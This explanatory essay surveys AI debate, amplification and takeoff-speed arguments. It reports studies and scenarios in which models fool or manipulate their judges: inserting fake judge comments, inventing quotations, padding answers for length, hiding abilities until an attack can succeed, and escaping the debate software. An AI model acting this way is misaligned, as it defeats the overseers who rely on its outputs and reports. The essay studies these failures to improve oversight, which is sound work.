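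In the first row, H answers the question alone. In the second, Alice offers a solution, such as a completed Sudoku grid, and H checks it. This is like a person scoring an AI's work, and it fails when the person can't recognise a good solution. Once Bob can reply, Alice wins only if H still accepts her solution after hearing the best objection Bob can find. Each further turn lets debate handle harder problems. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. These include perfect play in any game with a reasonable limit on its length.

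The proof uses the fact that every problem in PSPACE has an equivalent formula like the one in the last row. Alice chooses the values after "there is" and Bob chooses those after "for every", so the formula is true exactly when Alice can win.

Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge can settle a question too large to check. There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice says there are seven. She must then split the range in half and give a count for each half, and Bob picks a half whose count is wrong.

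| Disputed range | Alice's count | Her counts for the two halves | True counts | Half Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 7 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 | 2 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 | 1 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four halvings, Alice has to claim that 15 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 3 × 5. She could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but her counts for the two halves must add up to the wrong total she has just defended, so at least one of them is always wrong. If she had said six at the start, Bob would have had nothing to dispute. Doubling the range adds only one halving, so a dispute about the first billion numbers takes about 30 halvings. The judge has to check some addition and test whether one number is prime.

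The theorem assumes that the judge never makes a mistake and that both sides play perfectly. In the example, Bob has to know the true count for each half. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), which studies how a single AI could prove its answers without an opponent, notes that the 2018 result gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues called the result an analogy and did not expect practical systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

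Nobody has proved that P and NP differ, either. OpenAI and Anthropic published faster algorithms for a central NP problem in autumn 2026, but these leave the question open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. If P equaled NP, the judge could compute alone anything that a debate with a fixed number of turns could settle.

Halving also works for a long simulation. Alice gives its state at the middle and the end, Bob says which half is wrong, and they keep halving until they disagree about a single step. But this works only if the simulation involves no chance. If every step involves a coin toss, Alice can choose heads 100 times in a row. No single toss looks suspicious, although the whole sequence has a probability of about one in 10³⁰. The 2018 paper left this problem open.

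### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The paper's one completed experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw an image that the judge could not see. The researchers assigned one debater to be honest and the other to lie. Each named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one inked pixel at a time until the judge had seen four or six. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise digits from a few random pixels.

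| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest wins, liar not committed | Honest wins, liar committed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Lying is much harder when the liar has to commit to a claim. A liar who has said "8" has to make the pixels look like an 8, while an uncommitted liar wins if the judge settles on any wrong digit. To be fair to the committed liar, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of them worked. The most successful lies passed off other digits as an 8 or a 9, for example a 5 as an 8. The rules probably helped these lies, because debaters could reveal only inked pixels, so an honest debater could not show the judge a blank spot where an 8 would have a stroke.

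Instead of training debaters, the researchers had both sides choose their pixels by the same kind of tree search that AlphaGo Zero uses, with 10,000 trials per move and full access to the judge. The result is therefore good evidence that honesty has an advantage in this game when both sides play very well, but it is no evidence that training would produce such players. The debaters' advantage over the judge was that they could see the picture, which *AI safety via debate* uses as a substitute for greater intelligence.

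Some people also informally played a version in which two debaters saw a photograph of a cat or a dog, argued about it in words, and could each reveal one pixel. Suppose Alice says truthfully that a certain spot is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the spot, so Bob has to invent something about those places too. Eventually they disagree about the colour of one pixel, and Alice reveals it. The researchers reported that lying was extremely difficult if the players knew the game.

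### Debate and amplification

Irving and colleagues divided amplification into three parts and matched each to a part of debate. (In the October experiments, one expert, H, did the work of both the Questioner and the Checker.)

| Amplification | Debate |
|---|---|
| An Answerer answers the question | A debater answers the question |
| A Questioner asks subquestions, imitating a person | A second debater raises objections, trying to win |
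| A Checker turns the replies into a final answer | A judge decides who won |

In theory, debate and amplification can solve the same problems. The complexity class PSPACE has two equivalent definitions, one based on games with a polynomial number of moves, as in debate, and the other on questions that split into subquestions to a polynomial depth, as in amplification. In practice, debate assigns a reward to the whole exchange and uses reinforcement learning, while the simplest kind of amplification corrects each step and uses supervised learning. Irving and colleagues thought developers could adjust these features in either scheme.

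They considered the second row the more important difference. Suppose there are 1,024 holiday destinations and a person can compare only two at a time. Amplification has to run something like a ten-round knockout tournament, starting with 512 comparisons. In a debate, Alice names the best destination she knows and Bob names a better one if he can, so the judge makes only one comparison. Debate can therefore work even when no human could think of the right subquestion. This addresses part of Christiano's 2016 worry that people might be unable to split up hard tasks. Amplification gains the same advantage if developers train the Questioner to expose the Answerer's mistakes, but the Questioner then no longer imitates a person.

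The drawback is that debate trains powerful systems to convince people, which the three researchers admitted sounds dangerous. They considered rewarding both agents when both are honest, but no one has a definition of honesty to base the reward on, and agents rewarded together could agree on the same lie. They decided it was safer to keep the agents in competition.

### Judges who already believe the lie

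If Alice opens with a false claim the judge already believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind, because his argument may depend on premises that both agents know are true but the judge rejects. Psychologists use the term *belief bias* for the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion.

*AI safety via debate* argues that judges probably need only a certain minimum ability, above which the debaters' ability limits how well debate works. If people fall short of that minimum, developers could use several judges, give more weight to the better ones, train them, or avoid questions that people judge badly.

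Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested this with 507 people, using claims about little-known developments in science and technology. By design, about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, individual judges improved from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent correct. Judges did not improve when a single AI argued for one answer. Groups of judges with weighted votes improved from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

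These results support both the central idea and the use of several judges. But there were only two possible answers, so an individual judge who had read a debate did only slightly better than a coin toss. The debaters also had not been trained to win debates, and such training might teach them to exploit the judges. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that devices such as jargon, padding and fallacies moved people's verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

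A judge may also not understand the subject at all. Irving and colleagues imagine a proof thousands of pages long. Alice says the first mistake is on page 1,729, Bob defends that step, and they narrow the dispute to one small inference. It may involve "forgetful functors", a term the judge has never heard, but the judge can still see whether the conclusion follows from statements both debaters accept. Alice can't switch to a different mistake, because she has said that this is the first. The researchers expected readers to be uneasy about this kind of debate. They didn't know whether people are good at checking inferences full of unfamiliar words, or whether a debater could slip in a hidden flaw.

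### Arguments too large to search

In the prime-counting game, Bob can always tell which half is wrong, but in other debates a debater sometimes can't locate the error. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters could often build long arguments that both sides knew were wrong somewhere, but neither side knew where. Barnes and Christiano called this the *obfuscated arguments problem* and thought it might limit amplification as well as debate.

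They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. In a slightly tightened version of their example, Alice claims that the number is prime. If it weren't, it would have a prime factor smaller than its square root, so she picks a number X in that range and argues in two steps that there is no such factor below X and none between X and the square root. Bob can prove that the number isn't prime with a quick test that doesn't find its factors. He then knows that one of Alice's steps is false, but not which. If he could always tell which, he could keep halving the range and factor the number in about a thousand rounds.

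Bob can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument. Suppose one step in a 1,000-step argument is false. A judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1 per cent chance of finding it, so the judge will usually see ten correct steps whether or not the argument is sound.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think RSA-2048 would be a problem, because Bob could explain that factoring is hard and that Alice's failure to find a factor means little. In the physics arguments, they found nothing comparable for Bob to point out. They concluded that judges can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believed that many important decisions have no argument of either kind.

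One solution, proposed in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023), is to have Alice write out a complete argument in steps that people could check. The other debater points to a faulty step, and a person judges only that step. The number of human judgments stays the same whether the justification for a contract has a thousand steps or a million. An honest debater can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent who does exponentially more. The method also allows for chance, including people who don't always give the same answer to the same question, which resolves the problem of simulations that the 2018 paper left open.

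But the complete argument may be far too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI may reach its answer through short reasoning that takes an enormous number of steps to spell out for people. The debaters then have to explore the long version a piece at a time, and a dishonest debater can again hide flaws in it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) keeps the splitting but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the *prover*, divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the *estimator*, gives each one a probability. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues about that claim. If she can't find a mistake in his probabilities, he wins.

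This removes the advantage of an argument whose flaw nobody can find, because Bob no longer has to find it. In the RSA example, Bob can give each of Alice's two steps a probability of 50 per cent. To show that one of these probabilities is too low, Alice would have to know where the factor is. The proof shows that Bob needs only somewhat more computation than Alice.

Alice has a harder time when she is right. Suppose her argument has 100 independent steps, all of which must hold. If each step is 99.9 per cent certain, the argument holds with a probability of 90 per cent, but if each is 99 per cent certain, the probability is only 37 per cent. A tiny change in Bob's estimates therefore decides whether the argument succeeds, and the method rejects such arguments even when they are correct. Alice can be sure of winning only with a *stable* argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on small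 changes in the probabilities of its parts. A program supported by many overlapping tests might be stable, because no single test matters much. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the mistake.

The proof describes the best strategies but does not show that training will find them. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained provers and estimators to debate questions about long texts. The agents learned to exploit weak estimates, or settled into exchanges that conveyed nothing. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way models learn. However, their starting model had about a billion parameters and may have been too weak for the task.

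### Debates between language models

The strongest evidence that debate works as a training method comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a language model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics, with a smaller model as the judge. The model played both sides, solving a problem as Alice and criticising the solution as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether the solution was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob received the rest. The researchers knew the correct answers but did not use them in this training.

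When they trained Alice without Bob, she soon learned to fool the judge. Before a third of the training was over, she was pretending to be the judge or a critic in inserted comments in about 90 per cent of cases. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500. Alice's rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob in the game, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

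| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training with a judge alone and training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues consider this gain of only two percentage points less important than the method's steadiness during training. Developers who can't measure accuracy don't know when to stop training, so they need a method that doesn't get worse if they train too long.

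Without a word limit, though, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. The researchers capped his criticisms at 50 to 150 words and think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. When they made the judge much weaker, Bob invented quotations and the judge believed him. Letting Alice reply offset much of this problem. In a separate test, they rewarded Bob for leading the judge to the truth, and he learned very slowly, which casts doubt on the claim that lies are harder to defend than to refute. A judge can also check more in mathematics than in a question of policy or ethics.

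*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined when a critic helps a judge, without training any models. A strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles, a copy of it acted as the critic by agreeing or disagreeing with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The gain in the table is the number of points the critic added to a score of how well the judge separated right solutions from wrong ones, compared with hearing only the model that produced the solution.

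| Debater and judge | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Gain from a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |

The last two results are indistinguishable from zero. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the criticism instead of checking it. In the other three, the critic was better and the judge checked what it said. Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong solutions. A single criticism produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest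 that developers could test in advance whether a debate is worth holding.

Other results with AI judges are less consistent. In the study by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though that could have been chance. Larger panels of AI judges did no better. In panels of similar judges, those in the minority more often gave up a right answer than corrected a wrong one.

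In most earlier experiments, the debaters could quote from a text that was hidden from the judge. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, when nothing was hidden, debate between language models did not significantly beat asking the weak judge directly. The 2026 results are better on this point, since the judges could see the whole problem. They also suggest that the benefit may appear mainly during training, when an unopposed model has time to learn the judge's weaknesses.

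### Matched debaters and stable training

ALBA needed an overseer more capable than the system in training, and iterated amplification needed a team slightly ahead of it. Debate doesn't need a judge more capable than the debaters. The judge only has to settle the small dispute that remains at the end, which may take far less ability than answering the question. Gemini 3 Flash solved only one puzzle in eight by itself, but a critic made it a much better judge of a model that solved five in eight. The judge does seem to need some minimum ability, since Elasky and colleagues report in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate helped only judges above a certain level. But that minimum is fixed, so a judge above it doesn't have to improve every time the debaters do.

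Debate depends on two other conditions instead of a small capability gap. The first is that the debaters are about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Irving and colleagues proposed using the same network for both, so if one round of training makes Alice five times as capable, Bob gains the same abilities. A step that large would have left the overseer behind in ALBA, but it does not by itself leave Bob behind.

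However, sharing a network doesn't make the two agents equally good at their different jobs. Kenton and colleagues used one network, and Bob still overwhelmed Alice until they limited his words. The order of speaking can matter too. In the MNIST game with six pixels and a committed liar, the honest player won 90.4 per cent of the time moving second and 87.4 per cent moving first. "AI safety via debate" suggests having both agents speak at once, or giving one of them bonus points, as in Go.

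The second condition is that training stabilises. Irving and colleagues worried about a cycle in which both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. Then one starts lying again and wins for a while. Developers can train each agent against older versions of its opponent, but no theory guarantees that this works. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear cycles in their mathematics debates, after cutting the learning rate by three-quarters to keep training stable.

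People have time to correct a slow cycle. It is harder to deal with an agent that suddenly tries something much worse, such as manipulating the judge into a dangerous act or breaking into the software that runs the debate. Short statements make manipulation more difficult, and Bob can win by pointing out what Alice is doing. But *AI safety via debate* admits a dilemma. People are safer if the agents stay honest throughout training, and also if debate can correct a sudden large defection. If only the agents' honesty protects people, the system probably can't withstand a large disturbance, including a defection of this kind.

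Successful manipulation might be noticeable at first, for example because the agent that speaks first starts to win every time. The three researchers conceded that noticing it would not help against an agent whose first successful attempt lets it escape. Small steps therefore still matter in debate, even when the judge is far behind the agents, because they make the first attempt at an attack more likely to fail, as they do with approval-directed agents.

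## Whether the schemes depend on slow takeoff

Christiano's "Takeoff speeds" forecasts that AI will transform the world gradually. The forecast is about economic growth rather than training, but it is easy to assume that his training schemes depend on it because they all rely on something being gradual too. He published it in February 2018, a month before Cotra's summary of iterated amplification.

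### The four-year test

Christiano predicted that world output would double over some complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output now doubles about every 25 years, growing at just under 3 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 per cent a year.

If annual growth runs at 3, 6, 12, 25, 50 and then 100 per cent, output more than doubles over the four years before the last one, so the takeoff is slow. If growth instead stays at 3 per cent until the year it reaches 100, the takeoff is fast. Christiano thought AI capable of producing 50 per cent growth would probably arrive years, rather than months or decades, before AI capable of producing 100 per cent.

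Christiano was never certain that takeoff would be slow. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post summarising the dispute, reports that he gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. In an online discussion, he put it at around 30 per cent, with 10 to 20 per cent for the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected.

Christiano had meant his definition of fast takeoff to describe something more abrupt than anything in history. But Daniel Kokotajlo searched estimates of past world output for the research group AI Impacts and found two precedents from around the time farming spread. In both, output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long. Christiano conceded the point, though he was sceptical of the figures, which mostly reflect guesses about ancient populations.

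### Worse versions first

The argument for slow takeoff is that a worse version of something is easier to build than a good one, so it usually comes first, and that an AI slightly worse than an incredibly intelligent one would still change the world almost as much. If a company could raise $10 billion to train a system that could take over the world, Christiano expected that somebody would already have raised $5 billion six months earlier for a system that would merely transform the economy, and earned six months of enormous profits.

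He thought the history of technology supported his view, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. But there were strong reasons to expect a jump from nuclear weapons, and he had not seen equally strong reasons to expect one from AI.

Christiano thought the best argument against slow takeoff came from evolution. Chimpanzees have brains similar to ours, but they don't build cities. If the AI just before the first truly powerful one were like a chimpanzee, it would be of little use, and there would be hardly any warning. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so those abilities could leap ahead once they began to matter, whereas AI companies select for usefulness all the time. The Astral Codex Ten summary compares evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but forgets to hire salespeople. Its sales jump when it finally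 hires some, but few companies make that mistake.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to AI that improves itself. He expected an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement to come before one that is great at it. In 2021 he argued that if the last system could improve itself explosively in a day, a system built years earlier could have done so in a month, and the explosive improvement would have started with that earlier system.

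### Yudkowsky's replies

Yudkowsky went through the post line by line in September 2021. He accepted that every breakthrough has forerunners, but denied that they have most of the impact. As an example, he said that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency the year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

Yudkowsky drew a comparison with a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons releases the next. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons dies out within 10,000 generations if each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, but reaches about 22 million neutrons if each leads to 1.001. A 0.2 per cent difference in the design is enough to change the outcome. Yudkowsky expected self-improving AI to cross a similar threshold. He also thought Christiano had too easily explained away the comparison between chimpanzees and humans. Humans evolved to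 chip flint and outwit each other, and the same brains turned out to be good enough for building nuclear power plants. In his view, a fairly small change to a design can therefore bring many abilities at once, and AI researchers might come across such a change too.

Yudkowsky argued that the effects of AI may not grow smoothly even if its ability does. AI might design a vaccine in an hour instead of a day, but regulators would still take years to approve it. He mainly expected the economy to keep growing at about 5 per cent a year until the day AI killed everyone.

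An AI might also hide what it can do. If it could conceal 95 per cent of its actions from its operators, it would do nothing suspicious, because it would expect to be caught, but once it could conceal all of them, it might act at once. The operators would see a sudden change from good behaviour to an attack, even though the AI's ability to conceal its actions had grown by only 5 percentage points.

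Only some of these replies threaten the training schemes. If regulators keep AI out of the economy, takeoff will be fast by Christiano's test, but a laboratory can still train each system to be only slightly stronger than the last. The reactor argument is more serious because a small change in the training run might produce a much more capable system. The argument about concealment is more serious still because it applies even when every increase in capability is small. An AI that bides its time makes none of the early, clumsy attempts on which Christiano's defence of approval-directed agents relied.

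Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicted extraordinary events at the end but nothing distinctive beforehand. They looked for something to bet on and found little. Christiano also warned that he was predicting only that AI's performance would improve fairly continuously, not that AI was safe or that the risk would emerge gradually.

### Methods that keep working

Some years before "Takeoff speeds", in an essay preserved on Arbital as *Scalable AI control*, Christiano called a method *scalable* if it keeps working, and preferably works better, as AI becomes more capable. He wanted to avoid methods that would eventually break down or need a steady supply of new ideas to keep up. If a method met this standard, nobody would have to invent anything during takeoff, so it wouldn't matter whether takeoff lasted ten years or a month.

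Two simple training methods fail. In the first, a user rewards an AI by pressing a button whenever it does a task well. This becomes less safe as the AI improves. If it becomes a world-class party planner, it will have to produce plans that look good to the user instead of plans for good parties. In the second, a car learns to drive by copying a person. People take hundreds of milliseconds to react to brake lights, so the car will add the same delay however good its learning algorithm becomes, and it will fall behind its competitors.

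Christiano wrote that there is no single scale of capability, so a method can be scalable only with respect to a particular kind of progress. He asked only that a method handle simple, foreseeable kinds, such as faster computers and better ways of optimising a model. For systems that learn from rewards, he suggested imagining one that always finds the output with the highest possible reward, and asking whether the method would still work. ALBA passes this test only if its throttle can hold such a learner back, because otherwise the learner would find whatever output best fooled its overseer.

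In the slides for *Scalable AI control*, which have the same title as the essay, Christiano (2017) proposed building an aligned counterpart to each AI technique that people use. The counterpart should be nearly as efficient as the original, and should remain so "as the ingredients improve". One of the unsolved problems listed in the slides is that the expert must train a *weaker* agent.

The goal and the problem are compatible only if better ingredients, such as a new learning algorithm, do not force developers to take larger steps. A new algorithm may make it possible to train a system 100 times as capable as today's, but developers can still use ALBA to get there in small rounds if they can stop at any point along the way. The scheme then depends on how well they can control a training run.

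The essay also shows that Christiano was planning for failures he thought would probably not happen. He guessed that AI would probably turn out well even without special work on control. He compared himself to a car company engineer who thinks about crashes to find useful safety features, without predicting that the cars will crash.

### A fast climb in small steps

In a 2018 interview, Christiano illustrated how close an overseer should be to the system it oversees with the example of a team of 20 AI systems checking one that is very slightly smarter than they are. By "slightly" he meant that the team is "one gradient step behind". A gradient step is the smallest adjustment that training makes to a network, and a large training run makes many thousands of them, whether it lasts a week or a year.

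In the interview, Christiano also described how a continuous takeoff could still be quick. He used a rough scale of animal brain sizes, from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with each step about ten times the size of the one before. He said the argument for fast takeoff that he found most persuasive was about speed. If AI advanced by the equivalent of a doubling in brain size every three months, there would not be many months between the first useful systems and ones that gave their owner a decisive advantage. On this scale, a human brain is about 100 times the size of a crow's, a difference of between six and seven doublings, which would take about 20 months.

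Suppose ability rises in proportion to brain size and a laboratory wants to limit the gain from each training round to 5 per cent. Each doubling then takes about 14 rounds, so the laboratory has to complete a round about every six days for 20 months. That may be possible if software does the checking, but six days is very little time if people have to investigate each new system before approving it as an overseer. Christiano expected humans to play a minimal part in the loop by the end of training, which removes the delay but leaves the last and most powerful systems supervised only by other AI systems.

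### Time to find mistakes

A finished method could run quickly, but none of these methods is finished. Nobody has solved informed oversight, and the 2018 experiments did not test alignment. Developers who used amplification on a powerful system would probably discover new problems and need time to fix them.

In the 2018 interview, Christiano said a slow takeoff would let people see AI systems go wrong and learn from it before a mistake could end the world. He compared a fast takeoff to pressing one button, after which the AI either destroys the world or doesn't. In a slow takeoff, people press a new button every day, and a mistake makes for a very bad day but doesn't end the world until perhaps the sixtieth button. He expected a year or two in which many researchers would be scrambling to fix an obvious problem.

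*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar argument about institutions. It tries to set out the best case for OpenAI's strategy, though its two writers were not fully convinced by that strategy. It argues that safety research and government policy have to keep pace with AI, which is easier if AI does not advance in sudden bursts.

How useful the extra time is depends on whether weak systems fail in the same ways as strong ones. Christiano thinks they often will. He has argued that researchers can almost certainly study reward hacking in the laboratory in advance, and test remedies well enough to expect them to carry over to more dangerous cases. He put the chance of being able to do the same for an AI that deceives its developers during training at more than 50 per cent, if such deception is a problem. That leaves a considerable chance that the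 failure people most need to practise on will not appear in time, and Yudkowsky's argument about concealment is a reason to put that chance higher.

Slow takeoff also makes more overseers available. A company that has just trained a system five times as capable as its last one might hire other firms' systems as overseers, since those firms are likely to have systems two, three and four times as capable as that earlier system. Christiano expected early developers of human-level AI to find a world already full of AI that was almost as good. Such a world is also harder to attack. He said that an AI trying to take over every computer on the internet would find that much dumber AIs had already taken the easy ones.

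This remark also shows the plan's weakness. A borrowed overseer is useful only if it is aligned, and the systems that have already broken into the computers that were easy to hack presumably are not. The forum post *how do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes* finds that slow takeoff is more likely to end well but is not unambiguously safer.

### Rivals who skip the extra cost

Christiano told the 2018 interviewer that competition is, in a sense, the only reason there is a problem. If people could opt out, they could develop AI as slowly and carefully as they liked. But he added that most people also want nicer things next year, and he guessed that the problem might be a third as large without competition.

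Competitors matter to these schemes because careful training costs more. Christiano guessed that the cost of a given level of AI ability was halving every six to twelve months. At that rate, a method that multiplies costs by f leaves its user log₂ f halving periods behind an equally well-funded rival. The table applies this to the overhead Christiano hoped for in ALBA, the overhead of the 2018 experiments, and the slowdown he thought almost certainly fatal.

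| Cost compared with ordinary training | Delay if costs halve every 12 months | Delay if costs halve every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3 months | 1.6 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 10 times | 40 months | 20 months |

A developer that is a year ahead of everyone else could afford to double its costs. In the fast takeoff that Yudkowsky describes, the leading project might be that far ahead, or at least have a few months in which nobody else could do anything comparable. Christiano thought either was less likely in a slow takeoff, where the leader has competitors close behind and little room for extra costs. The leader also can't restrict its AI to a few tasks that are easy to supervise, because customers will want AI for everything and other firms will sell it to them.

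Slow takeoff therefore makes a general, low-overhead method *more* necessary. This helps explain why, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano wants aligned AI that can compete with unaligned AI, whereas MIRI is more willing to settle for an AI with very narrow abilities. A narrow AI may be enough for a project with a long lead and one decisive use for it, but it is much less useful to a company in a crowded market.

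Governments or companies could also agree that everyone must meet the same safety standard. A slow takeoff gives them more time to negotiate, but time alone does not remove the difficulty Christiano saw in verifying compliance. A company can hardly prove to a rival that it is following the rules without revealing enough for the rival to copy its work. Showing the rival its code is not enough, since the real research might be happening elsewhere.

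### A tenfold jump

In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, a laboratory's AI produces an exciting result, so the staff give it ten times as much computing power. Suppose this makes the learner ten times as capable. The effect depends on the scheme and on whether the jump is in the capability the learner could reach or in the capability it already has.

The first case is ALBA, again with A1 at 1.0 and B1, the overseer of A2, at 1.3. If the extra computing power only raises the highest level that training can reach, the throttle holds A2 at 1.2. The developers then reach 10 in the usual way, in 13 rounds of 20 per cent each. ALBA therefore survives this kind of improvement in the ingredients, as Christiano wanted his methods to do.

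The result is different if the throttle has a gap, so that the smallest possible increase takes A2 from 1.1 to 10. B1 then has to score a system almost eight times as capable as itself, and the oversight lemma no longer applies. The developers could discard A2, but they have no way to train anything between 1.1 and 10. They could try to strengthen the overseer without further training by building a team of B1s, then a team of those teams, and so on. If each layer adds 30 per cent, they need nine layers to get past 10. Each layer uses 100 calls to the one below, so a single judgment takes 100⁹, or 10¹⁸, calls to A1. At a million calls a second, that would take about 32,000 years, which is longer than any realistic takeoff would allow.

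The amplification method of October 2018 does better at first, because X learns by imitation. If X becomes a ten times better learner, it copies the answers of H's team more accurately, but imitation does not directly train it to give better ones. Imitation is an imperfect limit on ability, as the letter-joining experiment with Llama-2 showed, but X is still more likely to end up near the team's level than at ten times that level.

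If X trains on the team's *scores* instead, it can become far more capable than the team. The team soon catches up, because its members are averages of recent versions of X. Once the average consists mostly of the new X, the team is ten times as capable as before and slightly more capable than X again. By then, however, X has spent hundreds of batches learning from an overseer it could fool, so the argument that alignment passes from one system to the next no longer holds. If X learned to deceive the old team, the new team consists of deceivers, and nothing in the loop corrects this.

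Debate handles a jump in capability best, since Alice and Bob share a network and grow stronger together. But the jump may improve some skills more than others. If Alice becomes ten times better at building an argument whose flaw nobody can find, and Bob only twice as good at finding flaws, the judge will hear more convincing lies than before. A jump also makes sudden defection more likely, and debate might not withstand it.

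### Measured success across a gap

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how the chance of successful oversight changes with the gap in general ability, measured in Elo points, between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. The researchers treated oversight as a contest between the two and had language models of different strengths play four games. In one, the stronger side debated in front of a judge. In others, it hid a flaw in a program or concealed its role in the party game Mafia.

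They then modelled a chain much like Christiano's, in which a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which becomes the trusted model for the next step. These are the estimated success rates when the final system is 400 points above the first overseer:

| Game | Successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one in a direct contest, which is one way to quantify a tenfold difference. Debate has by far the highest success rate, as the comparison above suggests, but it still fails almost half the time. All four success rates fall further with larger gaps.

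The estimates come from curves fitted to games, and losing a game is very different from losing control of an AI. But they count against the idea that small steps are enough by themselves, because the risk of failure accumulates with each step, as errors do in ALBA. If a climb takes 4 steps and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time, the whole climb succeeds 66 per cent of the time. Dividing it into 20 steps raises this to 82 per cent if each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, but lowers it to 54 per cent if each succeeds 97 per cent of the time.

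### Continuity without a calendar

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, which relies partly on amplified oversight, states the assumption more exactly than Christiano did in 2018. It assumes manageable steps, which it calls *approximate continuity*, meaning that general abilities will not jump far when inputs such as computing power and research effort rise gradually. The plan explicitly does not assume that progress will be gradual over time (a slow takeoff), since AI may speed up AI research and bring the next increase in inputs much sooner.

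Under this assumption, DeepMind needs its methods to work only for the next few increases in scale. Researchers can test them on each new generation of models and revise them for the next. This is a weaker standard than Christiano's scalability because it relies on further innovation. It also makes calendar time matter again. If a new generation arrives every two weeks, researchers have two weeks to notice that a method has failed and replace it, unless AI systems do that work as well.

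Evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether steps in capability stay manageable. Log-perplexity can fall gradually while abilities arrive in bursts, as OpenAI found with mathematics. That fits Yudkowsky's point that smooth progress on one scale can look abrupt on the scale people care about. But weaker models had already become useful at step-by-step reasoning, so the bursts had some forerunners, whereas his reactor comparison suggests there would be none. The practical danger is that an overseer one generation behind may be slightly worse than the new model at predicting text but far worse at checking a proof.
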